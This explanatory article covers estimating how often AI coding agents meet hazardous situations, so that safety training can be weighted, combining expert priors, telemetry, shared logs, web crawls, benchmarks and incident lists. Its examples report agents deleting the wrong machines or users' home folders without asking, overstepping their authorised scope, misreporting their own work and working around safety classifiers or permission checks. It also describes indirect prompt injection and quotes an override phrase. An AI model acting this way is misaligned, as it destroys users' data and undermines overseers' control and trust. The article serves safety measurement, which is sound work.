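# Estimating how often an AI agent meets hazardous situations by combining expert judgement, pilot counts and early deployment data

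## What is being estimated, and why does training need it?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or make purchases. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many practice tasks, called episodes, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the result. To make an agent safe, developers put hazardous situations into some of these episodes. They must then decide how much weight to give each kind of hazard, which depends partly on how often the agent will meet it in real use. Before release, they have only expert opinions, perhaps a small trial and some indirect indicators. Counts from real use come later. Other fields have long had this problem. Nuclear engineers, for example, must estimate the rates of events that may never happen at a given plant, and they do so by combining that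 plant's record with the wider industry's.

The running example is a coding agent with shell access, which lets it run operating system commands much as its user could. Most deletions are harmless, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one such agent, simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1 to 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

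A hazardous situation is a point in a task where the agent could take an action that would cause serious harm, whether or not it does. In this case, the situation arose when the three names did not turn up, and it would have been just as hazardous if the agent had stopped to ask. Taken literally, this definition covers too much, because an agent with full shell access could erase the user's files at any moment. A usable count needs a narrower rule. In the running example, a situation counts only if the task calls for a deletion or an overwrite and at least one plausible way of doing it would destroy data the user wants to keep.

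### Frequency, failure and severity

Hazard frequency is the number of such situations per 10,000 sessions. Failure probability is the chance that the agent takes the harmful action once it is in one. Severity is the average size of the loss when it does. Their product is the expected harm:

expected harm = hazard frequency × failure probability × severity

Suppose the agent meets 4 deletion hazards per 10,000 sessions and fails in 5% of them, and the user loses 10 hours of work each time it fails. The expected harm is 4 × 0.05 × 10 = 2 hours per 10,000 sessions. Severity has to be averaged over failures rather than over all hazardous situations for the product to be exact, because an agent may well be more careful when more is at stake.

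*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard safety engineering definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Hazard frequency and failure probability are the two factors that make up the probability of harm. Keeping these two factors and severity separate helps because different remedies act on each. A sandbox that confines the agent to one project folder removes many hazardous situations, training lowers the failure probability, and backups lower the severity.

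Many published percentages measure only failure probability, and they are easy to misread. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents benign requests and used fixed tests to check whether the agent finished the job and whether it did a specific kind of damage along the way. One request was for a script that would append one file to another and could be run again without adding the same content twice. The agent met that condition by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to modify. Across the frontier agents in the study, 58.2% of runs completed the job but also caused the damage. However, Chen and colleagues had searched for tasks that led to damage. They reworded each source task up to five times until some agent caused damage, and kept the 150 best of the 1,046 resulting candidates. If an agent met 4 situations like these per 10,000 sessions,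 a failure probability of 58.2% would produce a little over 2 failures, whereas someone who mistook that figure for the rate in ordinary use would expect 5,820.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's test of destructive actions, in which testers plant user changes in the agent's workspace and check whether the agent leaves them alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance, so it failed in about 17% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a different set of deliberately adversarial workplace tasks, the same model took a destructive action 2.9% of the time and its successor, Astra, 0.0%. The gap between Sol's two results suggests that the failure probability depends strongly on which situations the testers build, and perhaps on how many of the tasks include a tempting deletion. Neither result measures how often users create such situations.

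Misbehaviour rates from real or simulated traffic are already the product of hazard frequency and failure probability. OpenAI takes recorded internal coding sessions, lets a new model continue from a point in each, and has a monitor grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. On a matched set of sessions, OpenAI found about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models start from the same points, they start with the same hazards, so most of that difference should come from failure probability. The grades only rank severity, so somebody has to convert them into a quantity such as hours of lost work before severity can be multiplied in.

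### The unit of exposure, and the agent's own part in it

A frequency needs a denominator, and developers use different ones. OpenAI forecasts violations per 100,000 conversation turns (8.6 for breaches of its harassment policy by GPT-5.6 Sol). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that certain incidents, in which the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a secondary source, gives rates of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulations of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Such a percentage has a very different meaning depending on whether it is a share of turns or of sessions.

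The frequency per session can be much higher than the frequency per completion. If an event occurs once per 10,000 completions, it occurs 40 times per 10,000 sessions when each session has 40 completions, and 400 times when each has 400. If a product's sessions grow longer, its frequency per session will therefore rise even if nothing else changes. So the developer has to choose the unit of exposure before asking experts for a number or starting to count. Sessions are convenient here because a training episode usually represents one session, though it is prudent to log tool calls as well.

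Even with the unit fixed, the frequency depends partly on the agent's own behaviour. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained that most often the agent had tried to redefine $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent's workaround created the hazard a few steps before the deletion, so the user's request need not have contained any danger. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that this almost always happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox or an automatic reviewer.

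Hazard frequency therefore depends on the agent, the product settings and the users. An agent that learns to create temporary directories in the standard way will stop meeting the $HOME hazard, even if it would still handle that hazard badly. OpenAI's method of continuing recorded sessions captures this dependence only partly, because a different version of the model often produced the earlier steps of each session, where an agent creates its own hazards.

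### Counts and uncertainty

Even if the developer knew the frequency exactly, the counts would vary from week to week. The standard description of that variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If λ is the hazard frequency and E the exposure, in units of 10,000 sessions, the probability of counting n hazardous situations is

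P(n | λ) = (λE)ⁿ e^(−λE) / n!

With λ = 4, a run of 10,000 sessions produces 4 hazardous situations on average, but 2 or 6 would not be unusual. In 2,000 sessions the average is 0.8, and the chance of seeing none is 45%, so a trial of that size with no hazardous situations is weak evidence that they are rare. Real use will also sometimes break the assumptions. For example, one customer whose nightly script leads the agent into the same hazardous situation can add dozens of counts that are not independent, and the totals then vary more than the formula predicts.

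In practice the developer knows n and wants λ. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the developer believed about λ before seeing the count, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(λ | n) ∝ P(n | λ) × P(λ)

The posterior probability of each possible frequency is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed count at that frequency. For example, a developer might think λ is either 1 or 4, with even odds, and then count 3 hazardous situations in 10,000 sessions. Under the Poisson formula, that count has a probability of 0.061 if λ is 1 and 0.195 if λ is 4. The posterior probability that λ is 4 is therefore 0.195/(0.061 + 0.195), or about 76%. A realistic prior covers a continuous range of frequencies, but the same rule applies.

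### From the frequency to the importance weight

If training episodes resembled ordinary use, the agent would rarely practise on the hazard. At a rate of 4 hazardous situations per 10,000 episodes, a run of 100,000 episodes contains 40, and an agent that fails in 5% of them makes 2 mistakes to learn from. Developers can oversample the hazard instead. If 5% of episodes contain it (a training share of 5%), the same run gives 5,000 hazardous situations and about 250 mistakes.

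Oversampling distorts the training data, since hazards now appear 125 times as often as in deployment. To correct for this, the developer multiplies each episode's contribution to training by an importance weight, which is the deployment frequency of that type of episode, as a fraction of sessions, divided by its share of training. For episodes with a deletion hazard, the weight is 0.0004/0.05 = 0.008. Ordinary sessions make up 0.9996 of deployment and 0.95 of training, so their weight is 0.9996/0.95, or about 1.05. After weighting, hazardous episodes again account for 0.04% of the total. Oversampling therefore leaves the hazard's importance unchanged, but it replaces a very noisy signal from 40 episodes with a much steadier one from 5,000. The hazard's importance has to come from the size of the penalty for a destructive deletion, which reflects the severity of the harm.

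An error in the estimated frequency changes the hazard's weight by the same factor. If the true frequency is 12 per 10,000, the weight should have been 0.024, so the developer who used 0.008 gave the hazard a third of the correct weight. The error barely changes the weight on ordinary sessions.

That matters only if acting safely has a drawback. If an agent can avoid a harmful deletion without inconveniencing anyone, it should do so however rare the hazard is, but often it can't. Suppose that users request a deletion in 2,000 of every 10,000 sessions, that 4 of these requests are hazardous, and that the agent cannot tell which. Asking first takes a minute and prevents the loss, while a wrong deletion wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Asking therefore saves time on average if more than one request in 600 is hazardous. At 4 in 2,000 (one in 500), the agent should ask. If the true number is 2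 (one in 1,000), it should go ahead. An error of a factor of two thus reverses the right policy, although the mistake wastes little time so close to the break-even point. A tenfold error would waste much more. An agent trained on the 5% share without weighting would learn to ask even where the question is almost always a nuisance.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance weights, a standard statistical tool, to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They alter a model so that it produces a rare failure more often, then multiply each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one, which recovers the true rate. On two small models, this worked for events as rare as one in a billion. They measured failure probability for a fixed input and did not test the weights in safety training. They warn that weights become huge when the altered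 sampling neglects cases that matter in the original, and this danger applies to training too. A hazard that occurs 1% of the time but makes up only 0.01% of training episodes would get a weight of 100, and a handful of episodes could dominate the run.

### Setting the share by severity or difficulty

Some developers would ignore frequency when deciding what share of training to give a hazard. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so during reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI's account justifies this by the models' weakness and doesn't mention how often real users make such edits. That is reasonable up to a point, because an agent learns little from episodes it already handles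 safely every time. The argument for considering severity is that a hazard that could wipe out a production database deserves practice even if it occurs in only one in a million sessions, especially when nobody trusts that estimate.

A classical rule for stratified sampling combines these considerations. It estimates an overall average with the least noise from a fixed number of samples by giving each group a share proportional to its frequency times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the running example, a 5% chance of losing 600 minutes has a standard deviation of about 131 minutes. If losses in ordinary sessions have a standard deviation of about one minute, the hazard's weight is 0.0004 × 131 = 0.052 and the weight of ordinary sessions is 0.9996 × 1, so the hazard gets almost exactly 5% of the samples. Difficulty matters because a group in which the agent never fails has no spread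 in outcomes and gets no share, and severity matters because large losses widen the spread. The rule minimises noise in an average, which is not quite the same as learning fastest, so it is only a guide to the training share.

A developer who ignores the rule and sets the share purely by difficulty or severity still needs the frequency to set the importance weight, which has to change as real counts arrive, and to decide how many unnecessary questions users should tolerate. The frequency also determines how many failures to expect after training. If training cuts the failure probability per hazard from 5% to 0.1%, a frequency of 4 hazards per 10,000 sessions still leads to about 4 destructive deletions per 10 million sessions, and a frequency of 40 per 10,000 leads to about 40.

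## What does each source of evidence actually count?

Researchers who study AI agents usually count proxies for hazardous situations, such as tool calls that look irreversible, complaints from developers, web pages with hidden instructions, failures in staged tests, or accidents that made the news. Any of these counts can help a developer estimate how often hazards occur, but only if the developer knows what the count includes, what the researchers divided it by, and whose use of agents it describes.

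A count can be a biased estimate of hazard frequency in two ways. Measurement bias is an error in measuring the quantity the researchers set out to count, such as when they label some reversible actions as irreversible. Relevance bias is the difference between that quantity and the hazard frequency in the target deployment. A count of irreversible actions would have this bias even if every label were correct, because most irreversible actions are what the user wanted. Better labels reduce only measurement bias, and a larger sample of the same kind reduces neither.

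### Telemetry

Telemetry comes from real deployment, so it should be the best guide to what agents will meet there. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. Claude labelled each call, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls, or 80 per 10,000.

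To convert a rate per tool call into a rate per session, a developer has to multiply it by the average number of tool calls per session. Anthropic cannot supply that number for its API, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea. Its almost 18,000 coding sessions, which developers agreed to share, contain about 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 per session. At that length, if 0.8% of calls were irreversible, there would be nearly 9,000 irreversible actions per 10,000 sessions, whereas the running example assumes 4 deletion hazards. The figures need not conflict, since an irreversible deletion is hazardous only if it destroys something the user wants to keep.

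The same label also misses hazards. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines, it made tool calls that a labeller would probably mark as irreversible. If it had stopped to ask, the hazard would have been the same, but there would have been no such call to count.

A developer with access to its own sessions can do better by pulling out every session in which the task called for a deletion or an overwrite, whatever the agent then did. People could then check a random sample of these sessions for data that a plausible command would have destroyed. If 2,000 of every 10,000 sessions contain such a request and 4 of those are hazardous, the reviewers will have to read about 500 sessions for each hazard they find.

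Anthropic's researchers could not check their labels this way because privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying data. They compared Claude's labels with internal data where possible and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If Claude wrongly marked 0.4% of reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about half of the 0.8% of calls marked irreversible.

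Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from tests. It grouped similar calls into clusters and had Claude score their risk from 1 to 10. One of the highest scores, 6.0, went to a cluster in which agents built backdoors for stealing API keys and disguised them as ordinary features. Several such clusters look like security evaluations, and the researchers could not separate evaluations from real use. The data therefore probably overstate how often agents meet extreme hazards. But Anthropic's system also drops clusters with too few customers, which hides any hazard that only a handful of customers meet.

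Long workflows weigh heavily in a sample of tool calls, because a session with 200 calls has 20 times as many chances of selection as one with 10. Suppose that one session in ten has 200 calls, 0.2% of them irreversible, and the other nine have 10 calls each, 2% of them irreversible. The long session supplies 200 of every 290 calls, and the overall rate is about 0.76%. That rate is correct for the average call, but a product with only the short sessions would have a rate of 2%. Anthropic cites software engineering, with its repeated file edits, as an example of work that its sample over-represents. The distortion is therefore likely to be smaller for someone building a coding agent than for someone building a customer service agent.

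Early deployment data also comes mostly from new users, who more often see a deletion command before it runs and can reject it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and the figure is over 40% by 750 sessions. If destructive commands did damage only in auto-approved sessions, a move from 20% to 40% would double the damage even if the hazard frequency stayed the same. Experienced users interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which may prevent some of that damage. They may also give it more ambitious tasks, which would change the hazard frequency. Part of the pattern could be selection, since the people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Either way, the first weeks of telemetry probably understate the harm that will occur once more users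 are experienced.

### Shared session logs

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely see such telemetry, so they work with sessions that users have chosen to publish. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from public code repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io and agreed to publish the records. These developers are early adopters who work publicly, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

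Sessions are also missing when the user abandons all of the agent's output, because the logs reach the repository only with code that the user commits (saves to the project's history). This is a serious gap when counting destructive deletions, because a developer whose files were just deleted may have nothing to commit. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero for success, the average score would be 58.6 out of 100 instead of the observed 73.2.

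Even for the same product, different samples give different results. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, compared with about 45 in Anthropic's telemetry. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification much less often in the SWE-chat sessions. As SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories in April 2026 to 707 in September, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents and the change in contributors may each explain part of the rise.

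*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions: 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 that users of another logging tool had published. A language model searched these sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent, and a second pass rejected nearly half of its findings, leaving 16,118 breakdowns. A breakdown counted only if the developer visibly objected, so the count excludes cases where the developer quietly repaired the damage or never noticed it.

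Only 11 of the breakdowns did damage that was hard to reverse. In one case, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. Eleven in 20,574 sessions is about 5 per 10,000. Its closeness to the 4 per 10,000 in the running example is a coincidence, because the 4 are hazardous situations and the 11 are failures that drew a complaint. Some of the 11 also did not involve deletion, such as a software release that the user had not confirmed. If agents fail in 5% of hazardous situations, that many failures would require more than 100 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions.

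The count of 11 is unreliable. When experts checked 100 breakdowns, the model's severity label matched theirs in only 64. Hard-to-reverse damage is so rare in these data that a random sample of 100 would include a case only about 7% of the time, so the check provides very little evidence about that category. If the model missed such damage in one in 1,000 of the remaining breakdowns, there would be 16 more cases, more than doubling the total.

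Definitions can change a rate even more than labelling errors do. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026) used a model to judge 8,600 sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. It found severe overselling, in which the agent misleads the user about the state of its work, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, or 180 per 10,000. Tang and colleagues studied much the same behaviour and found about 3,600 breakdowns in which the agent misreported its own work, or roughly 1,800 per 10,000 sessions. The Transluce team counted sessions rather than separate episodes and kept only severe cases, which probably explains much of the tenfold gap, even though it did not require the developer to object.

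Commands are easier to count, because a program can do it without a judge. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports 19 recursive deletion commands, which remove a folder and everything in it, in 74 of its author's own Claude Code sessions. A safety script blocked 13 of them. The 19 commands amount to about 2,600 per 10,000 sessions, not far from the 2,000 deletion requests in the running example. The number of blocks doesn't measure how many commands were hazardous, because the script can block the deletion of a folder that holds nothing worth keeping. An agent that repeats a blocked command would also raise the count without meeting a new hazard. All the sessions came from one developer, so one unusual project could account for most of the deletions.

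### Web crawls

Some hazards come from what the agent reads. A web page can contain instructions, often invisible to human visitors, for an AI system to drop its task and do something else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If a coding agent looks up documentation online and the page contains an instruction to delete files, the agent faces a deletion hazard unrelated to the user's request.

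In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and other pages that only discuss prompt injection. Of the 15,387 cases they confirmed, 12,075 came from the crawl. These were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million searched. The other 3,312 cases came from targeted searches of two other services, Censys and Shodan, and can't be turned into a rate because they have no meaningful denominator.

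Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. A search for known phrases can miss instructions in other languages, in disguised or unfamiliar wording, and in images. The crawl also covers few pages behind a login, and a site could show the hidden text only to AI agents. The archive dates from October 2025, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

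Even so, an agent may meet affected pages at a lower rate than the lower bound for the web. An agent that reads 20 pages per session reads 200,000 pages in 10,000 sessions, and at 8 affected pages per million it would meet 1.6 of them on average. At 2 pages per session, it would meet 0.16. Both figures assume that the agent chooses pages at random from the crawl, which includes each URL once. Real agents are likely to return often to the same popular sites. The survey found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp rise beyond rank 100,000, so an agent that mostly reads well-known documentation may well meet fewer affected pages.

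The 9,676 affected pages are also clustered on only 285 hosts, and 359 pages on one site contained an instruction for AI systems to send the user to a different domain. An agent that works on such a site will meet the same instruction many times, while most other agents will never see it. The counts from different sessions will therefore vary much more than the Poisson formula predicts.

Most of the instructions would not cause serious harm even if an agent obeyed them. More than half of the 15,387 asked for garbage such as random numbers, and thousands more were defensive attempts by site owners to protect personal data or expose bots. Only 157 tried to inject commands, for example to delete files or database tables, and 13 asked for secrets, which together make up about 1% of the cases. If the same share held in the crawl, the 1.6 encounters per 10,000 sessions would fall to less than 0.02.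 Some of the text might never reach the model, because 5,408 of the crawl's cases were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with a page and a browsing tool may discard.

The chance that the agent obeys a hidden instruction is a failure probability. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing prompt injections. The closed-source models followed the hidden instruction in 0.6% of runs, compared with 8% for small open models that received the page as plain text.

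### Benchmarks

In a benchmark, researchers put the agent in a hazardous situation on purpose and record what it does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless-sounding requests, such as tidying a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. Each scenario had at least one trap like those credentials. They accepted a scenario only if a scripted careless agent set off traps that a scripted cautious agent avoided.

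Each of 76 hand-picked scenarios had two versions of the request, one that stated what the agent was authorised to do and one that did not. Claude Code, running on a model called GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. The files and traps were identical in both versions, so the hazard frequency stayed at 10,000 per 10,000 sessions while the measured rate of overstepping changed.

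That rate, like the 58.2% from VeriHarm-Bench, is a failure probability, so it cannot be used as a hazard frequency. It does not measure how often users keep their only copy of a password in a cluttered folder.

Even as a failure probability, the 17.1% figure needs careful interpretation. In a larger set of scenarios, where Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the request, the files and the traps, removing the statement raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The software around the model made a much bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent that asks before it continues. The automatic judge also made some scoring errors. People who rechecked 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the violations it had flagged and found none it had missed.

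A developer can still combine such results with data on real use. If half of the users who create this hazard state the scope and half do not, failure rates of 0.0% and 17.1% average to about 8.6%. Both the share of users who state the scope and the frequency of the hazard have to come from telemetry.

### Incident lists

Incident lists start from reports that harm has already happened. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and used other AI agents to compare each with the most detailed source available. The check led to corrections in 76 of the records, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, and the sources contradicted 2 more. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

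A list of verified reports shows that a hazard exists and gives a minimum for the harm. If a developer knows of 3 destructive deletions in its first million sessions, the true rate is at least 0.03 per 10,000 sessions, and it may be far higher if few users report their losses. A public list doesn't allow this calculation, because it covers many products and nobody knows how many sessions they have had in total. For the same reason, a rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that agents have become more dangerous or only that more people use them.

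Lists are more useful for finding out which kinds of hazard to prepare for. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as software tests that ran on the live database. That is a good reason to include such situations in training, but it does not show that 86% of all hazards are of this kind, because people may report accidents and attacks at very different rates.

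Wang and colleagues also used their list to estimate failure probabilities. They rebuilt incidents offline, each with a matching control that lacked only the hazard, and ran five current models on both. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. These figures probably overstate the failure probability across all situations of the same kinds, because some agent had already failed in each rebuilt situation, and situations that agents handle safely do not make the news.

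METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, and the mix depends heavily on who reported them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes only deliberate actions against the user's intention, so an accidental deletion of the $HOME folder would not count. It took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied the other 2 anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference may only reflect how much each company published, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

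### The likely direction of each bias

For a developer estimating how often a coding agent meets deletion hazards, the sources are probably biased in the following directions. The size of each bias is harder to judge, and the developer needs at least a rough estimate of it before combining the sources.

| Source | What it counts, and per what | Measurement bias | Relevance bias |
|---|---|---|---|
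| Telemetry: Anthropic | Apparently irreversible actions, per tool call | Too high for extreme risks, because of suspected evaluations; otherwise unclear, because a model made the labels | Too high, because users want most irreversible actions; partly offset by hazards that the agent avoided |
| Shared logs: Tang and colleagues | Hard-to-reverse damage that a developer objected to, per session | Unclear, because severity labels are unreliable | Too low, because it leaves out safe outcomes, silent repairs and abandoned sessions |
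| Command log: *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* | Recursive deletion commands, per session | Small | Too high, because many deletions are harmless; one developer may also be unusual |
| Web crawl: Khodayari and colleagues | Pages with hidden instructions, per URL | Too low, because the search covers only known phrases in text | Too high for serious harm and for agents that stay on popular sites; too low if attackers target the pages that agents read |
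| Benchmark: Qu and colleagues | Runs in which the agent oversteps, per staged hazard | Somewhat too high, because the judge flags some harmless runs | Cannot serve as a hazard frequency, because every scenario contains a hazard |
| Incident lists: Wang and colleagues, METR | Known incidents, with no exposure | Too low, because many incidents may go unreported; some details are wrong | Gives no frequency; favours failures that are severe, newsworthy or well documented |

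## How is expert judgement turned into a prior with a definite weight?

Before release, there are no counts of hazardous situations in the target deployment, so the developer has to ask people who know the product, its users and similar agents. The developer needs both an estimate from each expert, such as "about 4 per 10,000 sessions", and how confident the expert is in it, because that confidence determines how far the estimate should move when real counts arrive. Statisticians call the process of getting both from a person "expert elicitation", and many of its methods come from engineering.

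### Asking for a frequency

The question put to experts has to define the event and the exposure. If a developer asks how often the agent will "face a dangerous deletion", one expert may count every deletion request and another may count only lost files. A better question would state the rule for counting deletion hazards, then ask how many situations will meet it in 10,000 sessions after general release, with the default sandbox settings.

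Small differences in definition matter a lot when events are rare. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) describes a 1991 leak at a US nuclear reactor that averaged about 80 gallons per minute but briefly reached about 130. The threshold for a small loss-of-coolant accident, in which cooling water escapes through a break, was 100 gallons per minute. An official study counted the leak as one, but an official database did not. It would have been the only such accident at reactors of that type between 1988 and 2007, and counting it triples the estimated frequency, from 4.2 to 12.7 per 10,000 reactor-years.

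The developer then asks for quantiles, which are values that the true frequency has a stated chance of falling below. There are usually three: a lower bound that the true frequency has a 5% chance of falling below, an upper bound that it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below. Asking for the bounds first is sensible because people tend to stay too close to a number they have already given.

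Most experts are not statisticians, so the wording of the questions matters. *Expert Judgment in Maintenance Optimization* (van Noortwijk, Dekker and colleagues, 1992) proposes asking each maintenance engineer to imagine 100 identical components and say how many would fail in each of several periods. It cites earlier research in which people did better with "one in one thousand" than with 0.001. A computer program drew the answers as a bar chart, which the engineer could adjust until it looked right. For deletion hazards, experts would have to imagine a much larger group, such as 10,000 sessions, or almost every answer would be zero.

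### Fitting a gamma distribution

Suppose the expert gives a lower bound of 0.7 and an upper bound of 9.5 hazards per 10,000 sessions, which together form a 90% interval. To use this as a prior, the developer needs a full distribution that matches it. The standard choice for a Poisson frequency is the gamma distribution:

p(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

Here α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) is a constant for any given shape. The mean is α/β. The rate β is measured in units of exposure, here 10,000 sessions, and is not the hazard frequency, despite its name.

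The developer first finds the shape from the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, which depends only on the shape. This ratio is about 58 for a shape of 1, 13 for a shape of 2 and 8 for a shape of 3. The expert's ratio is 9.5/0.7, or 13.6, so the shape is about 2. The developer then finds the rate. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 1, the upper bound would be 4.74, so moving it to 9.5 requires a rate of 4.74/9.5, or about 0.5. The fitted mean is 2/0.5 = 4 hazards per 10,000 sessions, and the median is 3.4.

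The two bounds determine the gamma distribution's shape and rate, so the expert's middle value serves as a check. If the expert had given a middle value of 6 instead of one near 3.4, no gamma distribution would match all three answers well, and the developer should ask again.

The developer should also show the expert what the fitted distribution implies, preferably as counts. This one implies a 9% chance that the true frequency is below 1 per 10,000 sessions and a 4% chance that it is above 10. It also implies an 11% chance that the first 10,000 sessions will contain no deletion hazards. If the expert finds 11% absurdly high, they have probably set the lower bound too low.

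### How much the prior weighs

The gamma distribution is convenient because its two parameters behave like data. In *Is eliciting dependency worth the effort* (2021), Schwarzenegger, Quigley and Walls give the standard formula for the mean after n events in an exposure of E:

posterior mean = (α + n) / (β + E)

Updating the prior adds new events to its shape and new exposure to its rate. A prior with shape 2 and rate 0.5 therefore counts as much as 2 hazardous situations observed in 5,000 sessions, and those 5,000 sessions are called its prior-equivalent exposure. A pilot of 2,000 sessions would carry less weight than the expert's prior, and a first week with 100,000 sessions would carry 20 times as much.

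The prior's weight comes entirely from the width of the interval. If a second expert gave the same mean of 4 but a 90% interval of 2.3 to 6.1, the prior would have a shape of 12 and a rate of 3, equivalent to 12 events in 30,000 sessions. The second expert would then have six times the influence of the first only because they expressed more certainty.

Because so much depends on the width, it helps to estimate the weight a second way, by asking what data would change the expert's mind. Van Noortwijk and colleagues suggest asking how an estimate would change after a certain number of new failures, then solving for the number of "virtual observations" that would explain the answer. They repeat the question for several cases to see whether the answers agree.

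In the running example, the developer could ask what the expert would think if the first 10,000 sessions contained no deletion hazards. Under the fitted prior, the estimate should drop from 4 to 2/1.5, or about 1.3. Suppose the expert says it would drop only to 3. Solving 4β/(β + 1) = 3 gives β = 3, a weight of 30,000 sessions, which matches the more confident expert's prior. The expert's interval and reaction to new data therefore imply different weights, and the developer should show the expert what each answer implies and ask which one to revise.

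### Overconfidence

Experts usually give intervals that are too narrow. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) includes a small test of this. Before the experts estimated how often reactor pipes break, they and some of the staff practised on questions with known answers, such as how many American men were aged 65 or over and how many of them had diabetes. They gave 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten.

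| Practice question | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| Number of men aged 65 or over | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Rates of six chronic conditions among them | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Ratio of those rates, men aged 45–64 to men 65 and over | 69 of 96 (72%) |
| Ratio of those rates, men under 45 to men aged 45–64 | 68 of 96 (71%) |

Of the 299 intervals, 206 (69%) contained the true value. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes the better results on ratios as support for asking experts to make comparisons instead of giving absolute numbers. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the best result came from an absolute number. The questions were also about public health, so they tested whether the experts tended to be overconfident more than what they knew about pipes.

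Overconfidence gives a prior too much weight. If the interval from 0.7 to 9.5 really has only about a 70% chance of containing the truth, a shape of 1 and a rate of 0.2 fit better. The prior-equivalent exposure falls from 5,000 sessions to 2,000. The mean rises from 4 to 5 because widening the distribution stretches its upper tail more than its lower one.

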